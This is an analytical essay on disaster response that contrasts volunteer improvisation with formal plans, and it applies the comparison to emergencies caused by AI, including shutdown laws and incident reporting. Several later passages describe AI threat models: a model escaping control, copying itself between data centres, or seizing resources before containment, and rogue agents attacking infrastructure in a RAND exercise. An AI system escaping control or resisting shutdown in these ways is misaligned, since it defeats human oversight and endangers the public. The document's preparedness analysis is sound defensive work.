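In Mexico City, a local Red Cross official had orders to go to the disaster zone and stop the organisation's own young members from attempting rescues. Most were adolescents, and the committee's chair thought the work too dangerous. The story, which Twigg and Mosel quote from the 1990 study, illustrates a dilemma for professional rescuers in most large disasters, when they need more help but may have to protect the people who offer it.

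For *Managing volunteers*, Barsky and colleagues (2007) held focus groups and in-depth interviews with members of the Urban Search and Rescue task forces, specialist teams in a programme of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Team members judged volunteers by their legitimacy, their usefulness, and the liability or danger they might bring. So a professional might accept a crane operator with a crane and turn away an equally willing passer-by. The rescuers' explanations of their choices may differ from what they did when tired and surrounded by a crowd.

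An Australian project looked at the same problem after the 2022 floods in northern New South Wales. UTS, the University of Technology Sydney, reports that Kate Delmo and her partners first held consultations with relief agencies and flood volunteers, then ran a simulation with emergency responders, including the state's emergency service, ambulance service and police. The simulation brought out four obstacles to working with volunteers:

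- Untrained and inexperienced volunteers are more likely to have accidents.
- They do not understand the agencies' strategy and priorities.
- They arrive in numbers that are hard to coordinate.
- They sometimes do things that interfere with the response.

All four obstacles are shortcomings of the volunteers, which is unsurprising in an exercise built around emergency responders. Volunteers might have listed different ones. The earlier consultations showed a lack of dialogue between the two sides, for which the agencies are partly responsible. Delmo also stressed that volunteers, unlike outside crews, know the terrain and the local leaders.

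### The agencies' reasons

The agencies' worries about volunteers have a factual basis. After the 1995 earthquake on Sakhalin, volunteers without proper equipment or technical knowledge made it harder to free some of the people trapped in collapsed buildings. Volunteers also often arrive without food, shelter or protective clothing, so they use up supplies meant for victims.

Legal liability is a further problem. It may be unclear who is responsible if a volunteer dies, or injures someone while working under an agency's direction, and volunteers often have no insurance. Agencies also lack the time to check professional qualifications or criminal records. An agency takes a serious risk if it lets a stranger who claims to be a doctor treat patients without checking, even though the claim may well be true.

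Overload may be the strongest reason. Between 30,000 and 40,000 unaffiliated volunteers came to the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001, and the American Red Cross received 22,000 offers of help in two and a half weeks. After the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, a government official complained that troops sent to do relief work ended up looking after the volunteers. Quarantelli observed that an agency has to take regular staff off other work to improvise training unless it has decided beforehand who will use volunteers, where they will go and who will supervise them.

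This argument also counts against the agencies, since their plans rarely account for volunteers, who turn up at almost every large disaster. Twigg and Mosel add that some agencies resent citizens' help because it implies the professionals are not good enough. Governments may also have political motives. After its slow response to the 1999 Marmara earthquake, the Turkish state moved firmly to control independent organisations. In Wenchuan, some local governments refused to let citizens' groups into disaster sites or share information with them.

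Agencies have sometimes managed better. After a gasoline explosion in Guadalajara, Mexico, in 1992, officials lent residents equipment, gave them technical support and organised them into semi-formal groups. This suggests that agencies can partly manage the hazards of untrained help, although it is easier to lend a jack to someone moving rubble than to give a stranger access to a hospital's patient records.

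### The elite panic argument

In 2008, Lee Clarke and Caron Chess offered a less charitable explanation of official behaviour, which they called "elite panic". They distinguished between elites who fear that the public will panic, elites who cause panic and elites who panic themselves. Later writers mostly use the term for officials who expect chaos and so withhold information, centralise control or send police and soldiers to keep order.

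Such expectations can distort a response. Emergency workers sometimes mistake survivors' own search and rescue for confusion because it happens without official direction. Security forces almost always deploy extra staff against looting, as Quarantelli noted in 1988, sometimes when their own officers have reported none. This leaves fewer officers for rescue work. Requiring armed escorts for relief convoys delays food and water.

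Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026), in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, reviewed 21 sources on how such beliefs affect police, fire and rescue services. They argue that the beliefs become part of training, exercises, plans and procedures, so they can influence responders who do not hold them. For example, if exercises never include volunteers, crews do not learn to work with them. The crews then treat real volunteers as a nuisance, and the volunteers become more disruptive because they lack guidance.

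Their clearest example of withheld information is the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The Japanese government delayed publishing forecasts of where the radiation would spread, saying they might cause panic. Residents therefore lacked information that could have helped them avoid exposure, and the government apologised in May 2011. Because the government itself gave fear of panic as its reason, the case is unusually good evidence for the argument. That explanation may be incomplete, though, since governments also hold back forecasts that are uncertain or embarrassing, and fear of panic may be a more acceptable reason to give afterwards.

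The general evidence is thin. Of the 21 sources Alkalai Tavori and colleagues reviewed, 13 were conceptual papers and six were qualitative studies. Only one study directly compared people who believed disaster myths with people who did not, and it measured which strategies they preferred rather than what they did in an emergency. They found no study of whether officials without these beliefs make different choices in practice. They searched for sources that discussed the influence of myths, which would tend to leave out accounts of emergencies in which officials held the same beliefs and acted sensibly.

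The term "elite panic" can mislead. A minister who delays a press release is not panicking in Quarantelli's sense. Calling the delay panic treats a deliberate decision as a loss of self-control, which is the same mistake researchers accuse officials of making about crowds. The term also blurs the difference between a mistaken belief and a reasonable worry. A fire chief who turns untrained helpers away from an unstable building may be right that it is too dangerous for them.

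The public and emergency workers share these beliefs with elites. Municipal emergency managers in Japan believed disaster myths about as much as the general public did, and studies found that British police officers and stewards believed them about as much as the public or only slightly less. In Israel, emergency workers believed some myths more strongly than the public and others to the same degree. Even an official who believed none of the myths might send extra police, because, as Quarantelli noted in 1988, the public often expects them to guard against looters.

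## The case for relying on improvised response

Officials who expect panic and looting tend to write plans to control the public. Russell Dynes, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center, thought this expectation had distorted emergency planning. He wanted planners to assume that residents, firms and volunteers will keep solving problems in a disaster, as they do every day.

Those who share his view point out that neighbours, new groups and even government agencies improvised a great deal in past disasters. No planner can know which roads a flood will cut or which official will be out of reach. If people are going to improvise much of the response anyway, the best preparation is to leave them room to do it and give them information, equipment and money.

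### Command and control against problem solving

Dynes (1997) makes the argument most fully in *La Planificación de Emergencias en Comunidades*, the Spanish translation of his 1994 article. He traces the usual American approach to emergency planning back to the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, which Congress passed with an enemy attack in mind. The new civil defence agencies assumed that former soldiers would make the best planners. Later, local governments often gave the job to police and fire departments, which already had a chain of command. When planners turned to chemical accidents and nuclear plants, they kept the same assumptions.

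Dynes called this the military model and summed it up as chaos that only command and control can end. He proposed a model of continuity, coordination and cooperation instead. Each model rests on six premises.

| | Command and control | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| **Disruption** | An emergency brings social chaos and a sharp break with normal life | It confuses organisations' routines but does not cause social chaos |
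| **Ability to cope** | People and institutions have very little | They keep their abilities but face new problems |
| **Structure** | Planners must create special structures for the emergency | Existing structures work best, and an artificial authority is neither possible nor effective |
| **Judgement** | Planners should distrust other people's decisions | Planners should build on people's ability to make sound decisions |
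| **Authority** | A hierarchy decides and issues official information | Many people decide in many places, so autonomy matters more than central authority |
| **Openness** | A closed system makes up for the weakness of civil society | An open system leaves room for flexibility and initiative |

Field research supports Dynes best on the first two premises. He added a study of 443 people who had jobs in emergency organisations during four kinds of disaster, none of whom left them for their families. In Mexico City, nearly half of the estimated two million volunteers worked for four days or more. Dynes concluded that communities in a disaster have plenty of willing people and too few useful roles for them.

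His fifth premise is weaker. Many people do make decisions independently in a disaster, but perhaps only because nobody has managed to coordinate them. Dynes wanted coordination too, through joint planning, rehearsals, personal contacts and shared operations centres. But he thought it a waste of time to set lines of authority beforehand, because authority in a disaster depends partly on who turns out to have the knowledge and resources.

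The response in Mayschoß only partly supports his view. The improvised crisis team there ended up directing the outside units, which is closer to a single command than to many independent decisions.

Dynes also inferred the military model's assumptions from plans and official practice, so its defenders might not accept his description. A fire chief can reject the idea that disasters cause social chaos and still want one person to decide who enters a damaged building. Dynes did not compare how well communities fared under the two models either.

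Dynes did not want to abolish planning, and he regarded the emergency services as central to any response. He cited the sociologist Gary Kreps, who argued that a response needs improvisation to adapt to changing conditions and preparation to be clear and precise, and who thought that preparation makes people better at improvising. Dynes objected to plans that try to script every scenario. Operators of American nuclear plants had to file detailed emergency plans to get a licence, and outside reviewers then usually demanded more detail. He thought planners should concentrate on communication and coordination instead.

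### The boats off Lower Manhattan

The evacuation of Lower Manhattan by water on 11 September 2001 is the best-known example of a response without a plan. After the first plane hit the World Trade Center, ferries that had been bringing commuters into the area began taking people out. In Professional Mariner's *A shining light in our darkest hour*, the head of NY Waterway, the port's largest private ferry operator, said that no central authority was coordinating anything yet, so his company went ahead. Tugs, yachts and sightseeing boats joined in. Crews gave passengers water and towels to wipe the ash from their faces, asked where they wanted to go and took them there.

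According to Mulvaney, boats had been evacuating people for close to two hours when the US Coast Guard called for "all available boats" at 10:45 a.m., and about 800 mariners on at least 150 vessels eventually carried nearly 500,000 people. Spilman estimates 300,000 to 500,000 people in about ten hours, while Powers and Daily (2010), in *Community Behavior and Response to Disaster*, give a range of 300,000 to a million. The spread in these estimates suggests that nobody kept a count, but even the lowest figure is very large for an operation without a plan.

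The Coast Guard therefore did not start the evacuation or take command of it. Evans's *Disaster behaviour (2)* quotes Kendra, Wachtendorf and Quarantelli, who thought it fortunate that nobody tried to impose a command and control model on the boats. Kendra said in a University of Delaware account that what leadership there was relied on communication and on "letting things happen when they worked". HuffPost described the argument he and Wachtendorf drew from their research as a challenge to planning, a core principle of disaster management.

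The official call still mattered, and may have brought in many of the boats. If the evacuation lasted nine or ten hours, about four-fifths of that time came after 10:45, and the totals do not show how many people had already crossed. The case is good evidence that people can start a huge operation without orders, but weaker evidence that they could have finished it without official help.

The task also suited improvisation unusually well. The attack had not damaged the boats, the crews could see the crowds on the waterfront, and each captain could take a load across the river without waiting for another crew. Restoring a payment network has few of these advantages, because its parts depend on one another and an outsider cannot see what has failed.

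### VaccinateCA and the missing doses

VaccinateCA faced a problem that was mostly about information. In mid-January 2021 California reported that it had used only 27 percent of the Covid vaccine doses it had received, which put it 49th among the states. Tim Schwartz asked a local pharmacist and searched the internet but could not find out where to get a dose (Iowa Public Radio, 2021). Supplies passed through several layers of government and many separate computer systems, so no office could see where all the doses were, although each pharmacist knew what was in their own freezer.

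Patrick McKenzie, an American technology worker living in Japan, suggested on Twitter that somebody build a website to list the doses. Another technology worker, Karl Yang, opened a group on the chat service Discord, and about ten coordinators worked through the night. The next day more than 70 volunteers made about 125 calls and found 24 places with vaccine, which the website listed at once. McKenzie became the group's chief executive and later told its history in *The story of VaccinateCA* (Works in Progress, 2022).

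On Day 8 the group made McKenzie chief executive and agreed to become a formal non-profit. On Day 12 a donated call centre in Guadalajara, Mexico, began work, and five agents there raised the total to over 500 calls a day. By Day 39 the group had found 1,025 places in California where people could get the vaccine. McKenzie paid the first costs with $20,000 of his own savings and then raised about $1.2 million, mostly from contacts in the technology industry.

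Calling also uncovered mistakes that no official had noticed. One volunteer told a Rite Aid pharmacist in San Bernardino County that the county's booking website did not list any Rite Aid stores. The chain had 13 pharmacies there with doses in stock but no appointments. The pharmacist called the county, which fixed the problem within about half an hour, and McKenzie estimates the fix released more than 500 doses. He had hoped to find many errors that large, but did not.

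The group's largest effect probably came through Google, which began using its data on 2 March 2021. Google told the group that this had added about 5,000 sites in California to the 127 for which it already had reliable information. Google wrote this to help the group raise money, so it had reason to overstate the effect, and many of the 5,000 sites may have had no vaccine at the time. But the gap between 127 and 5,000 is too large for overstatement to explain. The group later launched a national website, Vaccinate The States, and Marginal Revolution's *The Story of VaccinateCA* (2022) describes it as the US government's best source on where to find vaccines.

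The group's relations with officials began informally. California gave it a telephone contact who had no duty to answer, and the governor's volunteering programme sent it callers. Government bodies could not use volunteers' work directly, and officials told McKenzie that union rules were one reason. He found it harder to understand why no government had hired a call centre to make the same calls. He calculated that 60 agents could have rung all of California's roughly 6,000 pharmacies every day.

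McKenzie has said that the project probably saved a few thousand lives. He assumed that giving 10,000 people their dose one day earlier saved about one life, so saving a few thousand would take tens of millions of person-days of earlier vaccination. That is possible for a service that fed Google's search results, but nobody can observe when the people it helped would otherwise have found a dose. Helping someone find a dose that another person would have taken the same afternoon did not speed up vaccination overall, so the estimate depends on how many doses would have stayed in freezers without the project.

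### Duplication, danger and fairness

Improvisers often duplicate each other's work. Volunteers built similar vaccine websites in many other states, for example. Defenders can reply that these projects mostly covered different places, and that official bodies duplicated work too. Several California counties bought their own booking systems and refused to use the state's. Duplication is a more serious problem where people and vehicles have to share a space. A spare website does little harm, but in Mayschoß surplus helpers blocked the roads.

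Untrained helpers can also do harm. In VaccinateCA's first days, an official warned that a wrong listing could send an elderly person or a front-line worker on a wasted trip. McKenzie replied that this was a reason not to publish a wrong map, and that the group would publish now and keep improving. Callers recorded what pharmacists told them, and the website showed how recent each entry was. Five days later the same official praised the group's speed and its willingness to make the calls.

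That reply works because a mistake usually meant a wasted journey. Clumsy help at a collapsed building, as on Sakhalin, can do far more harm. Successes like the boatlift also attract more books and articles than failed rescues, so the famous cases probably make improvisation look safer than it is. Dynes's approach does not require untrained people to do dangerous work, but someone has to give them safer jobs, and that takes planning.

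Volunteers tire as well. VaccinateCA's engineers often worked through the night after a day at their paid jobs, and their willingness to ring pharmacies faded after the first days. McKenzie doubted that volunteers alone could make hundreds of calls a day for months. Members also had no legal protection for themselves or their families until they formed a company.

The objection that improvised help reaches people unequally is harder to answer. The same official pointed out that a map does little for people without smartphones, who were more likely to need the early doses. The group added Spanish and Chinese on Day 18 and eventually covered ten languages, and its data later became available to anyone searching on Google. But McKenzie acknowledged that getting a vaccine often depended on knowing someone who was good at dealing with the health system. He told his parents in Illinois which pharmacy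 chain to ring, and they had appointments within minutes.

He defended the website by comparing it to a supermarket. If customers can see every queue, some leave the longest one, and even the last person gets out sooner. That holds when there is spare capacity, as there was while doses sat unused. If every dose has a taker, better information only changes who gets one first, which favours people who are quick to use a website.

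Some officials wanted to reserve doses for residents of poorer neighbourhoods. VaccinateCA removed a pharmacy from its list if the pharmacist asked, but it did not feel bound by officials' objections. Where a pharmacist's practice differed from official policy, it usually published the practice. McKenzie argues that the residency rules often excluded the people they were meant to help, because those people were less able to prove where they lived. He may be right, but unlike the volunteers, the officials were accountable to voters.

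Volunteers cannot do some tasks, however well they organise. Nobody at VaccinateCA could legally give an injection or change the eligibility rules, so every success depended on a licensed pharmacist. In an AI-caused crisis, a skilled volunteer would likewise need permission to access a bank's servers.

### What the improvisers already had

Both groups already had resources to draw on. According to the University of Delaware, the mariners succeeded partly because they belonged to one community and knew each other, the harbour and their vessels very well. Some of the people, companies and agencies involved had worked together before, but many had not, according to the research grant for the boatlift study listed on Grantome. They shared a trade, and they had working boats and a marine radio network over which crews could hear one another.

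VaccinateCA's members had never run a health service, but they had other advantages:

- Most of the first volunteers were colleagues or friends of the organisers, who could trust them to enter data honestly.
- One volunteer had worked for a campaigning organisation, from which the group copied the practice of appointing a daily "call captain" to keep callers going.
- Three members were public relations professionals, and one coordinator worked at Google and found the right people there.
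- McKenzie's employer let him work on the project full time, and he knew executives who could lend a call centre on a handshake.

The new organisation relied on skills, equipment and trust that already existed. This partly supports the case for improvisation, because a community can find these resources in people who have never thought of themselves as responders. It also weakens the case for simply waiting for helpers to appear. A town with few skilled technicians, or whose technicians don't know each other, may get much less help than California did, and officials cannot create those ties once a crisis has begun.

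Planners who wanted to rely on improvisation would therefore have to prepare for it. They could keep an up-to-date list of contacts at each pharmacy, bank and utility, set aside money that a new group could receive within a day, and settle in advance who is liable for volunteers' mistakes. rai and NunoSempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, take VaccinateCA as their model of "fast, permissionless action", but they also want to hold drills and collect volunteers' details before a crisis.

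Preparation would matter most if communications failed. VaccinateCA's volunteers found one another on Twitter and Discord and worked by telephone, and an AI-driven attack could take down all three. A town without them would need meeting places people already knew about, like the church building on the hill in Mayschoß.

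## The case for formal plans and a clear chain of command

VaccinateCA's volunteers could find a dose of vaccine, but only someone with a licence could inject it. The response to an AI-caused crisis would involve many more acts that require legal authority. Even volunteers who organise quickly cannot close a data centre, order a company to switch off a model or make a developer hand over its records. Somebody must have the legal power to do these things, and a legislature is unlikely to draft those powers well in the first hours of a crisis. Defenders of formal planning can therefore accept most of what researchers have found about neighbours and volunteers and still want a government to settle certain powers in advance.

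### Powers that nobody can improvise

A data centre may run thousands of customers' programs beside the dangerous one, and some of those customers may be hospitals. If an official asks the operator to cut the power without a statute to back the request, the operator risks lawsuits from all of them, and its lawyers will reasonably want time to consider it. A law passed before a crisis can settle who may give the order and on what evidence, who pays for the damage, and how a court can review the decision afterwards.

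Information raises a similar problem, because the developer and the owners of the affected networks hold most of it and may fear that sharing it will expose them to legal claims or help a competitor. Anyone can issue a warning, but people usually check it with others before acting, and they have a reason to wait if two agencies contradict each other. If fake official messages were also circulating, it would help for residents to know in advance which office would warn them and through which channel.

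Speed is another reason to have formal plans. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and that states should have ready-made options to choose from. Using them would still depend on political will.

Regulators who already have authority can act fast. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators moved swiftly to restrict it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because they were worried about data security, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The regulators already had power over those bodies. However, the episode was mild, and the payment system was still working when they made the decision.

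None of this proves that a government needs a long plan, since a short law could name the official who may order a shutdown and leave the rest to judgement. Dynes doubted that planners could usefully set lines of authority in advance, but he drew mainly on disasters in which neighbours can start lifting rubble without anyone's permission.

### Reporting an incident and responding to one

Much AI law that people describe as emergency preparedness only requires companies to tell the authorities that something has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare the main rules in the United States and Europe. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes California's 15-day reporting limit, and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the proposal to shorten it.

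| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act |
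| California's November 2026 recommendations | 48 hours in place of 15 days | Not law |

Reporting duties matter because officials cannot respond to something they have not heard about. But a report does not assign anyone a task, and in past disasters information has often gone to the wrong person. A notice about a developer's runaway model would do little to help a city water department decide that night whether to disconnect its pumps, unless someone was responsible for passing it on.

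Senate Bill 53 at least sends the reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must also send it summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed linking incident reporting to emergency response. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a structured argument that it does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument, including a near miss, would count as an incident. The company would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the model and order the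 company to improve its safeguards. Ortega limited the proposal to publicly released models. That leaves a gap, because many of the incidents that alarmed officials in 2026 began in companies' testing environments.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) is federal guidance on testing from the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for protecting networks. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They include shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before restarting an agent and notifying the government. The guidance's definition of a control incident covers only actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. An attack by a criminal using a public model would therefore fall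 outside it, although people left without electricity would need the same help.

### China's general plan

China has put AI into its general emergency planning. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security as areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

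- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, applied the same phases to AI in a September 2025 guide. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The levels are meant for companies that offer generative AI services, so an incident's level in the guide does not by itself determine how the national plan would treat it.

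Zhang and colleagues think Chinese rules still deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security faults, and that preparation for catastrophe remains underdeveloped. They propose that companies commit to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in the equivalent of fire escapes. Much of the writing on AI emergency preparedness also emphasises prevention, which leaves open how people would get food, cash and reliable information if prevention failed.

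### American and British proposals

The United States has a federal plan for large cyberattacks, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016, and CISA published a draft update in December 2024. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes the draft's six-level scale, from white to black, where black means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. An AI agent's attack on the power grid could reach that level as easily as a foreign army's.

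It is less clear who would handle the AI side. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that the new task force did not include CISA, and experts warned that this could hamper its work with critical infrastructure operators. President Trump had defended a hands-off policy on AI regulation in September, according to CyberScoop's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026).

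Two years earlier, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had pointed to the unclear division of duties. It examined three scenarios: a model escapes control, a foreign actor steals a model, and users bypass a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It recommended a government unit for AI emergencies, a hotline with trained staff, regular drills and clearer duties for each agency. It also called for formal plans with triggers for activating them, and noted that the National Preparedness Report did not cover risks from AI.

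In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies still had no common framework for recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. The report recommends that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures, and that governments consider compulsory reporting.

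California has gone further than Washington. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked for advice on four legal changes: independent inspectors inside AI laboratories, independent checks on companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, and a wider definition of reportable incidents.

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes how companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and how the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so the company would normally act first.

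California legislators cannot introduce bills on reporting and shutdown authority until 7 December 2026, although governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on both. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that California and members of Congress made shutdown proposals in the same week. All of these proposals assume that somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe. Without an agreed trigger, an official might wait too long for certainty or, fearing disorder, order a shutdown too early.

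The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued in September 2025 that the British government lacked the emergency powers to handle an AI disaster, according to TIME. The Centre wants ministers to be able to make AI companies hand over information, give them binding instructions and, where needed, limit who can use their models. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it also wants the government to regularly test a "whole of society" response with leading AI companies, which bears more directly on civilian response than a shutdown power does.

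Some MPs have proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government close data centres if an AI system threatened a large-scale emergency (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). ControlAI, the campaign group behind the amendment, presents this as a last resort in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. A member of the House of Lords has proposed something similar. But a kill switch "only solves half the problem", as the headline of ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* puts it, because British firms depend heavily on foreign technology and a British minister cannot close data centres abroad.

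Shutdown powers would also do little about a stolen copy running abroad or a model that anyone can download. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of enough resources before anyone notices. A shutdown order could also interrupt services that depend on the model, and it would not repair a damaged payment network. After issuing the order, a government would still need some arrangement for many organisations to work together.

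### The Incident Command System

American emergency responders usually work under the Incident Command System. Fire agencies in California developed it after the 1970 fire season, when crews from different departments arrived with different radio frequencies, different names for the same equipment and no agreed commander. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the federal government made the system part of national policy and required states and cities to use it to receive some grants.

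The first qualified responder to arrive takes command and formally hands it over when someone better placed to lead arrives. At a small incident, the commander does everything. As an incident grows, the commander appoints people to run operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. Each person reports to one supervisor, who normally oversees three to seven people. The staff write a new action plan for each fixed period, often 12 or 24 hours. If several agencies have legal responsibility, their commanders can form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives.

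In a payments failure, the operations team would restore the servers, the planning team would track which banks were down, and the logistics team would find generators and spare staff. A technician arriving from another company would know whom to report to.

Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied how a large Californian fire department used the system. They found it much more flexible than its charts suggest. Officers built up the structure as they needed it and then took it down, moved people between roles, and let whoever had the relevant expertise make decisions, even if that person was junior. Crews could improvise within limits that everyone understood, and they worked hard to keep a shared picture of the incident.

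This is good evidence that a chain of command can leave room for improvisation. But Bigley and Roberts studied one experienced, professional fire department and had no comparison group that worked without the system. The flexibility they admired may have come as much from the firefighters' years of practice together as from the system itself.

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) were more critical in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (the National Incident Management System). Drawing on the work of FEMA's Urban Search and Rescue task forces in nine disasters, they found that the Incident Command System worked best when its users already formed a community, the tasks were routine to them, and few new groups and arrangements were emerging. They considered it a partial solution, suited to some organisations and incidents, and doubted that governments could use it to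 organise a whole society's response.

By those conditions, the system should work well for a power company's repair crews or a developer's security team. It should work less well for a group of a bank, an AI laboratory, a water department and a church. They have no common training, the tasks would be new to all of them, and the church cannot be expected to know the vocabulary.

The team in Mayschoß suggests a middle course. Its leader was a police officer trained in staff work, and its daily cycle of meetings and assignments resembled the planning cycle of the Incident Command System. Outside units accepted the team although no statute put the village in charge of them. Training in command methods apparently helped this new group, even though nobody had assigned command beforehand.

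### Ten criteria for a good plan

Quarantelli set out ten criteria for planning, which can be used to judge a plan before an emergency, and another ten for managing. The table applies the planning criteria to China's arrangements (the national plan and the TC260 guide together) and to the recommendations of Wasil and colleagues. The scores are rough because they are based on what the schemes provide for, and nobody has seen either scheme used in a large AI-caused crisis.

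| Good planning… | China's arrangements | Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| is a continuing process, not a document | Partly: companies should prepare and review their responses | Yes: regular drills, with changes to the plans afterwards |
| treats disasters as different in kind from everyday emergencies | Partly: the guide grades incidents by severity | Partly: expects effects to spread across departments |
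| is generic, not specific to one hazard | Yes: AI falls under the general plan and its four phases | No: separate plans for specific AI scenarios |
| relies on coordinating resources, not command and control | Doubtful: a unified system with set responsibilities | Unclear |
| sets general principles, not details | Partly: general phases, with detail in the guide | Partly: wants defined triggers |
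| starts from what is likely to happen | Partly: covers common faults as well as attacks | Partly: chooses plausible and worst-case threats |
| links levels of government and different organisations | Partly: national framework that reaches companies | Partly: federal agencies and other countries, but no cities |
| anticipates problems and possible solutions | Partly | Yes: looks for gaps in each scenario |
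| uses social science, not myths | Unclear | Unclear |
| separates planning from managing | Partly: preparation and response are separate phases | Partly: drills test whether the machinery works |

The Chinese scheme clearly does better on the third criterion. Quarantelli wanted generic plans because most of the work in a response is the same whatever the hazard. Finding out who needs insulin and getting messages to people without telephones is much the same task after an ice storm as after a cyberattack. With one general plan, officials also have one set of contacts, which they use often enough to remember. A separate unit for AI emergencies may know a great deal about models but not know who runs the city's shelters.

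Wasil and colleagues can reasonably reply that some of the work is specific to AI. A flood plan, for example, doesn't explain how to tell whether a model has copied itself to another data centre. The two approaches are compatible if the specialised part is a short annex to the general plan, covering who examines the model, who may order a shutdown and who passes the findings to the people running the wider response.

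The American proposal does better on the first criterion. Quarantelli thought the written plan was the least useful product of planning. The meetings, training and rehearsals that go into it teach officials what other organisations can do and who works there. Regular drills teach this directly. China's guide asks companies to prepare and to review their own performance, but Zhang and colleagues still thought it necessary to propose regular tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency.

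Quarantelli's criteria are not neutral between the four ways of organising a response. The fourth criterion counts against command and control, so a defender of the Incident Command System could fairly say that he had settled part of the argument in advance. The criteria also come from research on natural and technological disasters, and nobody has shown that plans with higher scores produce better responses to AI incidents.

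### The gap between planning and managing

The last of the ten criteria leads to the main objection to relying on plans. Quarantelli compared planning to strategy and managing to tactics. Planners prepare for the problems that disasters usually bring, while managers deal with the problems of a particular disaster, such as a collapsed bridge or a missing password whose holder can't be reached. A community with a good plan can therefore still respond badly. Mexico had a national plan when the 1985 earthquake struck, but its agencies mostly improvised.

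Plans can also do harm by persuading people that a problem is under control. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke studied plans for huge oil spills, nuclear plant evacuations and recovery from nuclear war. He called them fantasy documents because their writers had little experience to draw on and used them largely to reassure the public. An AI emergency plan could easily become one, since no country has yet been through the kind of crisis it describes. A shutdown procedure that a company has never tried on a running system would deserve the same suspicion.

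Defenders of planning can answer that preparation helps even when the plan fails. New York's emergency operations centre was in 7 World Trade Center, which collapsed on 11 September 2001. The city set up a replacement within days on a Hudson River pier, where it had been due to hold a bioterrorism exercise on 12 September. The city had no plan for losing the centre in an attack on neighbouring buildings. But staff had worked together in earlier exercises and emergencies, and they knew what the centre had to do and which agencies belonged in it.

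They can also answer that the gap is easier to find in a rehearsal than in an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four such exercises that RAND ran in 2025. Each lasted two hours and put ten or more people in the roles of the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players in total, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts.

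The players first learned that a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. One week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it and were spreading through digital systems worldwide.

Players kept returning to the question of who was responsible, because the best response to one attacker could rule out the best response to another. An attack by China would call for military preparations against it, while an attack by a rogue agent would call for rapid cooperation with Beijing to lock down networks. So they looked for measures that would be right in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

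Players wanted to shut down the riskiest systems without shutting down everything, but they did not know which systems those were, whether the government could shut them down, or which companies it would have to work with. All four groups wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care. Players concluded that they needed a detailed response plan made before the crisis, and that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

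The exercises were good at exposing missing knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that a plan would have solved the problem. The organisers set out to collect the capabilities and "playbooks" that players wished they had, so requests for plans were almost certain. No group had a plan to use during the exercises, and Smith and colleagues intend to try that in later runs. A two-hour discussion among advisers also cannot show whether an order would reach a substation and be carried out.

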